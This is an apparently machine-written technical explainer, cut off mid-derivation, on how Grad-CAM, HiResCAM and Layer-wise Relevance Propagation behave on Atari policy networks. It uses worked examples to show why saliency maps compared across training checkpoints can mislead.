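# Grad-CAM and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for reinforcement learning policies, and their reliability across training checkpoints

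## Convolutional policies, training checkpoints and saliency maps

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM) and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) are methods for making saliency maps, which are heatmaps laid over an image that score how important each pixel or region is to a neural network's output. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 and Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017, both for image classification. Researchers have since applied them to networks that play video games or control simulated bodies. A few have computed maps at many stages of a training run to describe how the network's use of its input developed.

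*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, reports that most experiments with saliency maps used Atari 2600 games. The usual network for these games has fewer than two million weights, so the results may not hold for larger networks.

### Agents, policies and values

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action and collects a reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In an Atari game, the observation comes from the screen, the actions are joystick moves and button presses, and the reward is based on the change in the score. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state s of the game, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a.

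The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. Saulières defines the state value V(s) as the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and the action value Q(s,a) as the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For example, if the ball in Pong is heading for the bottom corner while the agent's paddle is in the middle, V(s) is lower than it would be with the paddle already in place, and Q(s, down) is higher than Q(s, up). The ball's position affects both the state value and the action values. The score display could matter for V(s), because it shows how much of the game remains, but still be irrelevant to the choice between up and down.

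A deep Q-network (DQN) is a value-based agent. Its network estimates a value, Q(s,a), for each action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the largest estimate. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) describes this as choosing greedily. The agent also occasionally picks a random action to explore. Training pushes Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. It uses random batches from a replay memory, a store of past play. The replay memory in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) could hold a million time steps. QR-DQN, a variant of DQN, predicts a distribution of returns for each action instead of a single expected value.

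Actor-critic agents learn the policy directly. One part of the network, the actor, outputs action probabilities, and another, the critic, estimates V(s). During training, an action becomes more probable if it led to a better return than the critic predicted. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) both work this way, and PPO also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. Hickling and colleagues classify PPO as "policy optimisation", separate from Q-learning, but the PPO agents in the Atari studies also have a critic. Below, "policy network" covers both designs and means the network that turns an observation into action scores or action probabilities.

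### The standard Atari network

Nearly all of these agents share a design that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes it in full. A preprocessing step converts each 210 × 160 colour Atari frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 × 84, and stacks it with earlier frames to make an 84 × 84 × 4 input. A single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction, so the network needs several frames to have access to movement, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains.

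The input then passes through three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and sums the products. The grid of results from one filter is a feature map. The stride is the number of cells the filter moves between positions. Without padding at the edges, a filter k cells wide with stride s turns a grid n cells wide into one (n − k)/s + 1 cells wide. The three layers have filters 8, 4 and 3 cells wide, with strides of 4, 2 and 1, so the width shrinks from 84 cells to 20, then 9, then 7.

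| Stage | Filters and stride | Output | Screen area behind one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | 84 × 84 × 4 | one pixel of one frame |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 20 × 20 pixels |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36 × 36 pixels |
| Fully connected | none | 512 units | whole screen |
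| Output heads | none | depends on the algorithm | whole screen |

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, follows every layer except the output. All activations inside the network are therefore zero or positive.

The convolutional layers preserve spatial layout. The top-left cell of the 7 × 7 grid depends only on a patch of 36 × 36 pixels in the top-left corner of the screen, and its neighbour depends on a patch shifted by 8 pixels, so the patches overlap heavily. The fully connected layer loses this layout because each of its 512 units takes in all 3,136 numbers from the last convolutional layer. The connections between these two layers hold about 1.6 million of the network's 1.7 million weights. Much of the computation that turns "something is here" into "move left" therefore happens after the last layer with a grid on which to draw a map. Grad-CAM takes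 its map from a convolutional layer, and LRP has to pass its scores back through the fully connected part to reach the screen. The network combines information across time even earlier, because every filter in the first layer spans all four frames.

The algorithms differ in their output heads. The DQN code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the 512 units to one output per action. For Breakout, the four outputs are the Q-values of moving left, moving right, firing and doing nothing. An actor-critic agent has a policy head that outputs one number per action, which the program converts into probabilities, and a value head that outputs V(s). *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) runs all its algorithms on this architecture. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and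 colleagues, 2025) likewise uses A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN agents that are identical up to and including the 512 units. This makes comparisons between algorithms cleaner, but it also means that in the A2C and PPO agents the same 512 units feed both the choice of action and the estimate of value.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first DQN paper, used a smaller network than the standard one, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters, and *Learning to Play* still presents that version. A table in *Analytically Tractable Bayesian Deep Q-Learning* (2021) lists the layers' grids as 20 × 20 and 9 × 9. A heatmap from the last convolutional layer therefore has 81 cells, compared with 49 in the standard network, so comparing heatmaps across experiments requires knowing which network each one used.

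### Checkpoints and the reward curve

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights at one point in training. Loading it restores the agent as it was then, and an experimenter can feed it any frame, including frames from late in a game that an agent that weak would never reach. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained agents on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks, and saved the network after every 100,000 weight updates. Each run produced 200 checkpoints, and they repeated the run six times.

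The usual record of training is the reward curve, which plots average score against training time. It shows how well the agent plays but not which parts of the screen it relies on, since networks that use different parts can earn the same score. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a Video Pinball agent that scored above human level without ever using the flippers. It nudged the table gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty, moving the ball back and forth over a scoring switch. Their LRP maps assigned no relevance to the flippers. A log of the agent's button presses would also have shown that the flippers went unused, so the case is better evidence of the score's limits than of the heatmap's value.

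In experiments by Beylier and colleagues, A2C and QR-DQN agents both reached about 400 points in Breakout. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the QR-DQN agents' scores fell close to zero, while the A2C agents' scores barely changed. This shows, without relying on saliency maps, that the two kinds of agent depended on the game's appearance in different ways despite their similar scores on the original game.

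### Three families of saliency method

Every saliency method needs a target output, the number the user wants explained, such as the Q-value of one action or the state value. Attribution means assigning scores to parts of the input by a stated rule. Beylier and colleagues sort these rules into three families.

Gradient methods use the derivative of the target output with respect to each input pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute the derivatives for all pixels. Grad-CAM is also a gradient method, but it takes the derivatives at a convolutional layer and uses them to weight that layer's feature maps. On the standard network's last convolutional layer, this produces a 7 × 7 map, which is then enlarged to screen size. Saulières counts seven works on reinforcement learning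 agents in the gradient family, four of which use Grad-CAM.

Perturbation methods alter part of the image and measure how the output changes. The version that Greydanus and colleagues published in 2018 for Atari agents blurs a small area, runs the network again, and scores the area by the change in the policy or the value. The method is easy to understand but requires a lot of computation. Blurring around each pixel of an 84 × 84 frame would take 7,056 forward passes, so the method treats pixels in groups.

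Relevance propagation methods such as LRP divide the value of the target output among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, then repeat this layer by layer down to the pixels. The share a unit or pixel receives is its relevance. The division rules keep total relevance the same from layer to layer, a requirement called conservation.

A toy example shows how far these families can disagree. A network has two input pixels and the output q = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂. In one frame, x₁ is black (0) and x₂ is white (1), so q = 0.5. The gradient is 3 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The contributions to q are 0 and 0.5, so relevance propagation in its simplest form assigns all the relevance to x₂. Replacing each pixel in turn with mid-grey (0.5) changes q by 1.5 for x₁ and by 0.25 for x₂. All three calculations are correct. They differ because the gradient and the perturbation measure how q responds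 to a change in a pixel, whereas relevance propagation divides the current value of q between the pixels.

Lapuschkin and colleagues computed gradient maps for their Breakout networks and found the strongest values around the ball rather than on it. They interpreted these areas as the places where moving the ball would most change the predicted Q-values. Their LRP maps assigned the most relevance to the ball itself. They call the LRP result clearer, and the maps do look clearer, but they may not describe the network more accurately.

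Classifications vary, and Saulières's has a family of attention mechanisms in place of relevance propagation. These mechanisms are modules built into a network to make it weight some parts of the image more than others. The standard Atari network has none. Beylier and colleagues use an agent's "attention" to mean the share of a saliency map that falls on an object, which is measured from outside the network.

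### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it looks sensible to a person. Saulières reports a related distinction from the evaluation literature between "fidelity", how closely an explanation matches the model's decision process, and "persuasibility", how well it satisfies the user.

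A saliency map that highlights the ball in Pong looks right to anyone who knows the game, even if the network doesn't use the ball. In the version of Pong that Beylier and colleagues programmed, the opponent's paddle is always at the height of the ball, so a network could get that height from the paddle and ignore the ball's own pixels. If a saliency method tends to highlight small bright shapes on a dark background whatever the network does with them, it will still mark the ball, and the map will be plausible but wrong. A faithful map would mark the opponent's paddle, and a viewer might well take that as a sign of a poorly trained agent or a broken method.

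Comparing maps across checkpoints adds a further difficulty. Suppose that an early checkpoint gives a map centred on the score display and a later one, for the same frame, gives a map centred on the ball. Beylier and colleagues argue that, because the frame is fixed, a change in the measured attribution must come from the weights. This holds for a deterministic method whose settings also stay fixed, but it does not establish how the change in weights altered the map. The agent may have come to depend on the ball, or its preferred action may have changed from "up" to "down", so that the two maps explain different outputs. The scale of the output can also change. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that better-trained networks generally predict higher Q-values, and because LRP divides up the predicted value, the relevance on an object can grow even if its share of the total stays the same.

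## What Grad-CAM computes in a policy network

Grad-CAM scores the cells of a convolutional layer's grid, not the pixels of the screen. Each map needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so an experimenter can compute one for every frame of a game.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016 preprint; 2017 conference paper) defined the method for image classifiers. The target output, y, is the score of one class before the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The formula accepts any output that has a gradient, so in a policy network y can be the score of one action, though choosing a different output can change the heatmap. Let Aₖ(i,j) be the activation of feature map k in row i and column j, and let Z be the number of cells in each feature map. In the last convolutional layer of the standard Atari network, k runs from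 1 to 64 and Z is 49.

The backward pass gives the derivative of y with respect to every activation in the layer, 3,136 numbers in all. Grad-CAM averages them over each feature map, which leaves 64 weights:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

The weight αₖ measures how y would respond, per cell, if feature map k rose by the same tiny amount everywhere. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and applies a ReLU:

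L(i,j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j) )

The result is a single 7 × 7 grid of non-negative numbers. Bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighboring cells, enlarges it to 84 × 84. Programs usually also rescale the values to the range 0 to 1.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to offer the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. To test faithfulness, they covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how far the class score fell, and compared the results with the Grad-CAM maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, which is weak agreement but higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 for the three earlier methods they tested.

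### Averaging and the position of objects

Some image classifiers end in global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean, Fₖ. A single layer of weights then computes the class score y = Σₖ wₖFₖ. Every cell of feature map k has the same derivative, wₖ/Z, where Z is the number of cells, so averaging the derivatives loses no information. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM values add up to y. Grad-CAM's predecessor, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), works only on these networks. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same map there, up to a constant factor.

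The standard Atari network has no such pooling. Each of its 512 fully connected units has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, so activity in one feature map can raise an action's score when it occurs on the left of the screen and lower it when it occurs on the right. Agents seem to play better when the network can use position in this way. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) trained PPO agents with and without a step that sums activations over each feature map's whole grid. Average scores were lower with the summing in all six games they tried, falling from 624 to 520 in Breakout and from 5,094 to 1,917 in the racing game Enduro. They suspect that the network had lost the positions of objects such as the ball and paddle. The summing also cut the network to about a seventh of its size, which may account for some of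 the drop.

When position matters, averaging can cancel out the derivatives. For example, a single feature map might have two cells, with activation 3 on the left and 1 on the right. The output head weights the left cell by +1 and the right cell by −1, as it might when scoring "move left". The score is 3 − 1 = 2. The derivatives are +1 and −1, so their mean is 0 and the Grad-CAM map is blank, even though the score depends only on this feature map. Multiplying each activation by its own derivative gives 3 and −1, which add up to the score. The table repeats the calculation with other weights.

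| Head weights (left, right) | Score | Mean gradient | Grad-CAM map | Elementwise product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 4 | 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| +1, −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 3, −0.5 |
| +1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| +1, −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0, 0 | 3, −2 |

With weights of +1 and −0.5, Grad-CAM marks the right-hand cell as support for the action, although it lowers the score. With weights of +1 and −2, the map is blank, although the left-hand cell contributes 3 to a score of 1. A real layer has 64 feature maps, which are unlikely to cancel all at once. But the same distortion can occur in each map before Grad-CAM adds them up.

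### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the problem to the averaging step. Because αₖ is a single number, it can only scale a whole feature map up or down or reverse its sign. Their remedy, HiResCAM, is the elementwise product from the example, summed over feature maps:

H(i,j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i,j) · ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

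If one dense layer follows the last convolutional layer, the derivatives are that layer's weights, and each cell's value is exactly what the cell adds to the score. Draelos and Carin prove this. They also prove that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical maps on networks with global average pooling.

They then measured how far each method's maps were from the true contributions in two image classifiers. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero, because the reference was the quantity it computes. Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the type of object. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers, who for most types of object judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object, so the less faithful maps looked more plausible.

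The proof does not cover the standard Atari network, which has two dense layers after the convolutions, and Draelos and Carin say that neither method has a guarantee in such cases. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active, so the HiResCAM values still add up to the action's score, apart from a constant that comes from the bias terms. But erasing the ball from the frame could switch some of the 512 units on or off, and the score would then change by a different amount from the one on the map. HiResCAM is still the better choice for a game because it keeps the differences between left and right that Grad-CAM averages away.

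### What the ReLU hides

Selvaraju and colleagues use a ReLU to drop negative values because, in a photograph, these probably belong to objects of other classes. Without the ReLU, the error rate in locating labelled objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Locating objects is a suitable test for an image classifier, but in a policy network the negative values may help explain the agent's choice. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, a shark on the left may lower the score for "move left", and that may be why the agent goes right. After the ReLU, the map for "move left" does not distinguish the shark from empty water. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradient to highlight whatever counts against the output, so computing both maps would reveal the shark.

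Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 then removes information about absolute magnitude. If the weighted sum is −5 in one cell and 0.02 in another, the finished map shows 0 and 1, and the second cell looks decisive. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network classified it as an airliner with near certainty. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a clear map for an action doesn't show that the agent is at all likely to take it.

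### Grad-CAM on an Atari actor-critic agent

Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied Grad-CAM to A3C, an actor-critic algorithm in which several copies of the agent play in parallel. Their target output was the actor's pre-softmax score for the chosen action, and they ignored the critic. They also replaced the final ReLU with an exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves positive values unchanged and compresses negative ones into the range between −1 and 0. Their stated reason was the "dying ReLU" effect, in which a unit gets stuck at zero and stops learning. But the last step of Grad-CAM is not trained, so the ELU only preserves, in compressed form, the negative values that a ReLU would set to zero.

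In Pong and the space shooter BeamRider, they compared a "Full Agent", trained on at least 40 million frames, with a "Half Agent", trained on 500,000 frames for Pong and 20 million for BeamRider. One author played an episode of each game, and both agents then processed hand-picked frames from it. This kept the frames from favouring either agent's style of play.

In several Pong frames, the Half Agent's maps centred on the ball as the agent moved up to meet it. The Full Agent had found a shot that won every round, and after playing it waited in the corner. It averaged 21 points, the maximum, against about 15 for the Half Agent. In BeamRider, the Full Agent's maps marked approaching enemies more strongly than the Half Agent's. They also highlighted the icons for the Full Agent's three remaining torpedoes, even in frames where the agent chose an action that would not fire one. Both agents tended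 to use up their torpedoes at the start of a level, so the icons may well have driven the choice to fire. Erasing the icons from the frame would have tested this, but Weitkamp and colleagues judged the maps by eye and left quantitative evaluation to future work.

Weitkamp and colleagues' Seaquest agent never learned to surface for air, and its Grad-CAM maps showed nothing on the oxygen bar just before it died. They suggest that the agent had not connected the bar with the end of the game, but a missing highlight is poor evidence for that. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) found that Grad-CAM failed to highlight the oxygen bar or the rescued divers in their own Seaquest agents. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method whose reliability is also disputed, highlighted both.

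### Inverted maps

Weitkamp and colleagues also report maps that they could not interpret. In some Pong frames, the map lightly highlighted the whole field except the ball, and in BeamRider it highlighted areas beside the enemies instead of the enemies themselves. They suggest that the agent may have been predicting where the enemies were heading. This is doubtful unless the network had some form of memory, because its input was a single frame, which doesn't show which way the enemies are moving.

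Other researchers have also seen inverted Grad-CAM maps. In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated drone to collect cubes and made Grad-CAM maps for three versions of its policy. One version was faulty and never turned left. Its map was brightest along the horizon and looked like a negative of the good policy's map. Rosynski and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps of Atari agents were often inverted, especially when the agent had trained poorly.

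The formula can produce this inversion even when the agent behaves normally. Suppose one feature map has activation 4 at the ball and 0 elsewhere, and another has activation 0 at the ball and 1 everywhere else. If their average gradients are −0.1 and +0.1, the weighted sum is −0.4 at the ball and 0.1 in every other cell. The ReLU and the rescaling turn that into 0 at the ball and 1 everywhere else. None of the three papers tested whether this was the cause. If inversion becomes rarer during training, maps from successive checkpoints could seem to show the agent starting to attend to the ball when only the sign of an average gradient had changed.

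### Where the highlight lands on the screen

In a network without padding, each cell corresponds exactly to one patch of the image, as *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) explains. In the standard Atari network, the patches for the 7 × 7 grid are 36 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart.

Plain enlargement spreads the seven cells evenly over 84 pixels, which puts their centres 12 pixels apart, at 6, 18, 30, 42, 54, 66 and 78. The true centres of the patches are at 18, 26, 34, 42, 50, 58 and 66. The middle cell is therefore in the right place, but the outermost cells are 12 pixels too far out. The figures in this table are calculated from the layer sizes, not measured.

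| Layer | Pixels behind one cell | True spacing | Spacing after enlargement | Outward shift of an edge cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 (20 × 20) | 8 × 8 | 4 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Convolution 2 (9 × 9) | 20 × 20 | 8 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Convolution 3 (7 × 7) | 36 × 36 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

A Pong paddle is about 16 pixels high on the original screen, or roughly 6 after preprocessing, so the shift at the edge is nearly two paddle heights. The highlight for an individual object can be further off. For example, a ball in row 50 can activate the bottom row of cells, which depends on rows 48 to 83, and the enlarged map centres that highlight on row 78. If an object is at the border, the outward shift can bring the highlight closer to it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that in CAM generally, an enlarged cell covers far fewer pixels than the cell depends on, so in the worst case the map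 misses the responsible pixel altogether. Here the enlarged cell covers 144 pixels, while the cell depends on 1,296.

Nikulin and colleagues avoid the problem in their maps by drawing each cell as the full patch of pixels it depends on, with brightness proportional to its value. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) instead spreads each value in a bell shape, because pixels near the middle of a patch usually have more influence than those at its edge. Both corrections make the map look less sharp but show positions more accurately. The misplacement is the same at every checkpoint, so it cannot create a change between two maps, but it can make a real change appear on the wrong object.

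### The choice of layer

Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps for photographs got steadily worse from the last convolutional layer to earlier ones. But for DQN-type and A3C agents playing Breakout and Seaquest, Rosynski and colleagues got the best results from the first convolutional layer. Maps from higher layers were more often inverted and less accurate in position. If their networks had strides like those of the standard networks, the shifts in the table would explain some of this inaccuracy.

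"Best" here means best-looking, which favors a first-layer map. Its 20 × 20 grid is fine enough to outline a ball, and its detail comes from filters that respond to small local patterns such as edges and bright spots. Everything the network computes after that layer, including the choice of action, affects the map only through 32 averaged weights. The map also merges the input frames. Rosynski and colleagues consider this a benefit because the ball's earlier positions appear as a trail, but the map cannot show which frames mattered.

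They also looked for signs that the maps were specific to the chosen action, such as a stronger highlight on the fish that the agent was about to chase or avoid, but found none. They suggest that the averaging in Grad-CAM may have obscured the difference between objects the network only detects and objects that determine the action. They also complained that maps from well-trained and badly trained agents looked much alike because the ReLU leaves only positive values, which is directly relevant to comparing checkpoints.

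## What Layer-wise Relevance Propagation computes in a policy network

LRP gives a score to every pixel of all four input frames, while Grad-CAM only scores positions in the grid of a convolutional layer. If the Q-value of "move left" is 6, the LRP scores should add up to about 6.

### Passing an action's score back to the screen

In a linear model, an input xᵢ with weight wᵢ contributes wᵢxᵢ to the output, which is the sum of these products plus a constant, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes. LRP extends this decomposition to a deep network by treating each unit as a small linear model of the units that feed it.

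Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define the method by constraints instead of a single formula. The output unit starts with relevance equal to the output itself. Each unit j then splits its relevance Rⱼ into messages R(i←j), one for each unit i that feeds it. The messages from j must add up to Rⱼ, and the relevance of i is the sum of the messages it receives:

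Σᵢ R(i←j) = Rⱼ

Rᵢ = Σⱼ R(i←j)

Together, the two equations guarantee conservation.

A policy network has several outputs, so LRP must start from one of them. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, point out that any deep reinforcement learning agent meets LRP's requirements if one considers only the output for the action of interest. That output is the action's Q-value in a DQN and its pre-softmax score in an actor-critic agent. Computing a relevance map then takes one forward and one backward pass.

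Conservation alone gives very little information about which pixels matter. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes two maps that satisfy it perfectly, one that spreads the output evenly over every pixel and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. Any information a map gives about the network therefore comes from the rule for splitting the relevance.

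### The propagation rules

Let xᵢ be the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight from i to j. The contribution of i to j is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. The sum of these contributions and the bias bⱼ is zⱼ, the value of unit j before the ReLU. The superscripts ⁺ and ⁻ denote the positive and negative contributions.

| Rule | Share of Rⱼ that goes to unit i | Where Lapuschkin and colleagues apply it |
|---|---|---|
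| Basic | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | nowhere |
| ε | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) | an image classifier, but no Atari agents |
| αβ | α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻ | Atari agents, above the first layer |
| w² | wᵢⱼ² / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ² | Atari agents, first layer |
| Flat | 1 / (number of inputs to j) | Atari agents, first layer, as an alternative to w² |

The basic rule divides Rⱼ among the inputs in proportion to their contributions to zⱼ. The bias's share is not passed back, so relevance is only approximately conserved. When zⱼ is close to zero, the messages can be many times larger than Rⱼ. The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. Like the bias, the constant absorbs some relevance, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

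The αβ rule avoids small denominators by normalising positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of Bach and colleagues, α + β = 1. The α1β0 rule ignores negative contributions. The rule usually labelled α2β1 has α = 2 and β = −1, so it doubles the positive term and subtracts the negative one. The version in the table omits the bias, which makes conservation exact but attributes the bias's effect to the inputs.

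Lapuschkin and colleagues propagate relevance back from the action with the highest Q-value, using the α1β0 rule down to the first convolutional layer and the w² rule from there to the pixels. They then sum the scores across the four frames, divide by the largest absolute value and enlarge the result to the size of the Atari screen. Using different rules for different layers is also common outside reinforcement learning. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the ε rule, with ε = 1, to the fully connected layer of a tissue-image classifier and an αβ rule to its convolutional layers. A complete description of an LRP map therefore includes the rule used for each layer.

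### One unit under several rules

Suppose an action's score depends on three features of a Breakout frame, with no bias. The ball has activation 2, the paddle 1 and the bricks 2, and their weights are 1, 1 and −1. The score is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

| Rule | Ball | Paddle | Bricks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| ε, with ε = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| α1β0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
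| α2β1 | 4/3 | 2/3 | −1 | 1 |
| w² | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Flat | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

All the rules except the ε rule conserve the total, but some assign the bricks negative relevance to the action, while others assign them positive or zero relevance. The basic rule matches what the unit computes, because removing the bricks would raise the score from 1 to 3.

At an earlier checkpoint, where the brick weight was still 0, the score for the same frame is 3, and the basic rule and the α1β0 rule both give 2, 1 and 0. Dividing by the largest value, as Lapuschkin and colleagues do, turns both the earlier α1β0 map and the later one (2/3, 1/3 and 0) into 1, 0.5 and 0. The normalised map is unchanged, even though the agent learned between the two checkpoints to hold back from this action when bricks are present. The α1β0 rule cannot show a newly learned inhibiting dependence because it sends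 no relevance along a negative contribution, however large.

Without normalisation, the α1β0 relevance on the ball and paddle falls to a third of its earlier value. This shows that the score fell, but not that the bricks caused the fall. The basic and α2β1 rules both assign negative relevance to the bricks at the later checkpoint. At the earlier checkpoint there are no negative contributions, so the second fraction in the α2β1 rule is 0/0. If the program sets that fraction to zero, the relevance adds up to 6, twice the score.

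In a larger network, inhibition can change an α1β0 map, but the change appears on inputs other than the ones responsible for it. Suppose the unit above is a hidden unit, and the action's score is the sum of its activation and that of a second unit, which responds only to the score display and has activation 3. The action's score falls from 6 at the earlier checkpoint to 4 at the later one, so the display's share of the relevance rises from half to three quarters. Someone comparing the two maps would conclude that the agent now relies more on the score display. But nothing connected to the display has changed. The bricks caused the shift, and they have no relevance at either checkpoint.

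The α1β0 rule also omits double inhibition. If the bricks suppress a unit that itself suppresses an action, they raise that action's score, but the rule passes no relevance along this path because it propagates only positive contributions.

Policy networks often have negative outputs, which cause another problem. A Pong agent's Q-values are negative when it predicts a loss, and the outputs of a policy head can have either sign. If the brick weight in the example were −2, the score would be 2 + 1 − 4 = −1. The α1β0 rule would then assign −2/3 to the ball and −1/3 to the paddle, even though both push the score up. It would still assign nothing to the bricks, which made the score negative.

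### Black pixels and the first layer

Lapuschkin and colleagues scale the input so that black is 0 and white is 1. A black pixel contributes 0 × w = 0 to every filter that covers it, so the basic, ε and αβ rules all give it zero relevance. Most of an Atari screen is black. If all the pixels under a filter are black, a positive bias can still activate the first-layer unit, but these rules cannot pass the unit's relevance to any pixel. Lapuschkin and colleagues use the w² rule in the first layer so that relevance can reach every pixel, including the background.

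The drawback is that the last step no longer depends on the image. Each first-layer unit divides its relevance over its patch of 8 × 8 pixels in four frames in proportion to the squared weights of its filter, whether the patch holds a ball, the edge of a brick or nothing. The pixel map is therefore the relevance in the first layer's 20 × 20 grids, blurred by the squared filters. The map still depends on the image, because the image determines which first-layer units are active and relevant. But the weights determine the fine detail within a patch and the split between the four frames.

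In Breakout, this affects the tunnel that a skilled agent clears through the bricks. The cleared area is black, so with α1β0 in every layer, it would have zero relevance at every checkpoint. All the relevance that Lapuschkin and colleagues measure there comes from the first-layer rule. A tunnel one brick wide is about 4 pixels across in an input 84 pixels wide. That is half the width of a patch, so some of the tunnel's relevance may come from units that respond to the bricks beside it. A network may also depend on the gap itself, and the w² rule would not distinguish the two cases.

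The blur also changes during training because the filters change. The flat rule ignores both the weights and the pixel values, so its blur is cruder but the same at every checkpoint. This may make it the better choice for comparing checkpoints.

Under the contribution-based rules, black pixels receive no relevance only because black is coded as 0. Suppose a programmer inverts the greyscale, so that black is 1 and white is 0, and adjusts the first layer's weights and biases so that every unit keeps its activation. The agent plays exactly as before, but under the basic rule the black background can now receive relevance and a white ball cannot. The w² and flat maps stay the same, which is a point in their favour.

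Montavon and colleagues derived the w² rule for inputs without upper or lower limits and marked it as unsuitable for pixels. For pixels they derived the zᴮ rule, which takes the limits into account. With black at 0 and white at 1, a pixel's share is proportional to xᵢwᵢⱼ if its weight is positive and to (1 − xᵢ)|wᵢⱼ| if its weight is negative. A dark pixel thus receives relevance where brightness would have suppressed the unit. This gives the background a score, and the scores still depend on the image.

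On a small network that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9, the w² rule produced blurred maps that were not quite aligned with the digits. The zᴮ rule's maps were also blurred, but they covered the digits fully and lined up with them. The comparison was by eye, but the theory also favours zᴮ for a game screen.

### The basic rule and gradient times input

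In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same result as a much simpler calculation, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Call the derivative for unit j gⱼ, and suppose that the unit's relevance is xⱼgⱼ. This is true of the output unit, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. The ReLU leaves an active unit unchanged, so xⱼ = zⱼ, and the message to unit i is

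(xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · zⱼgⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ

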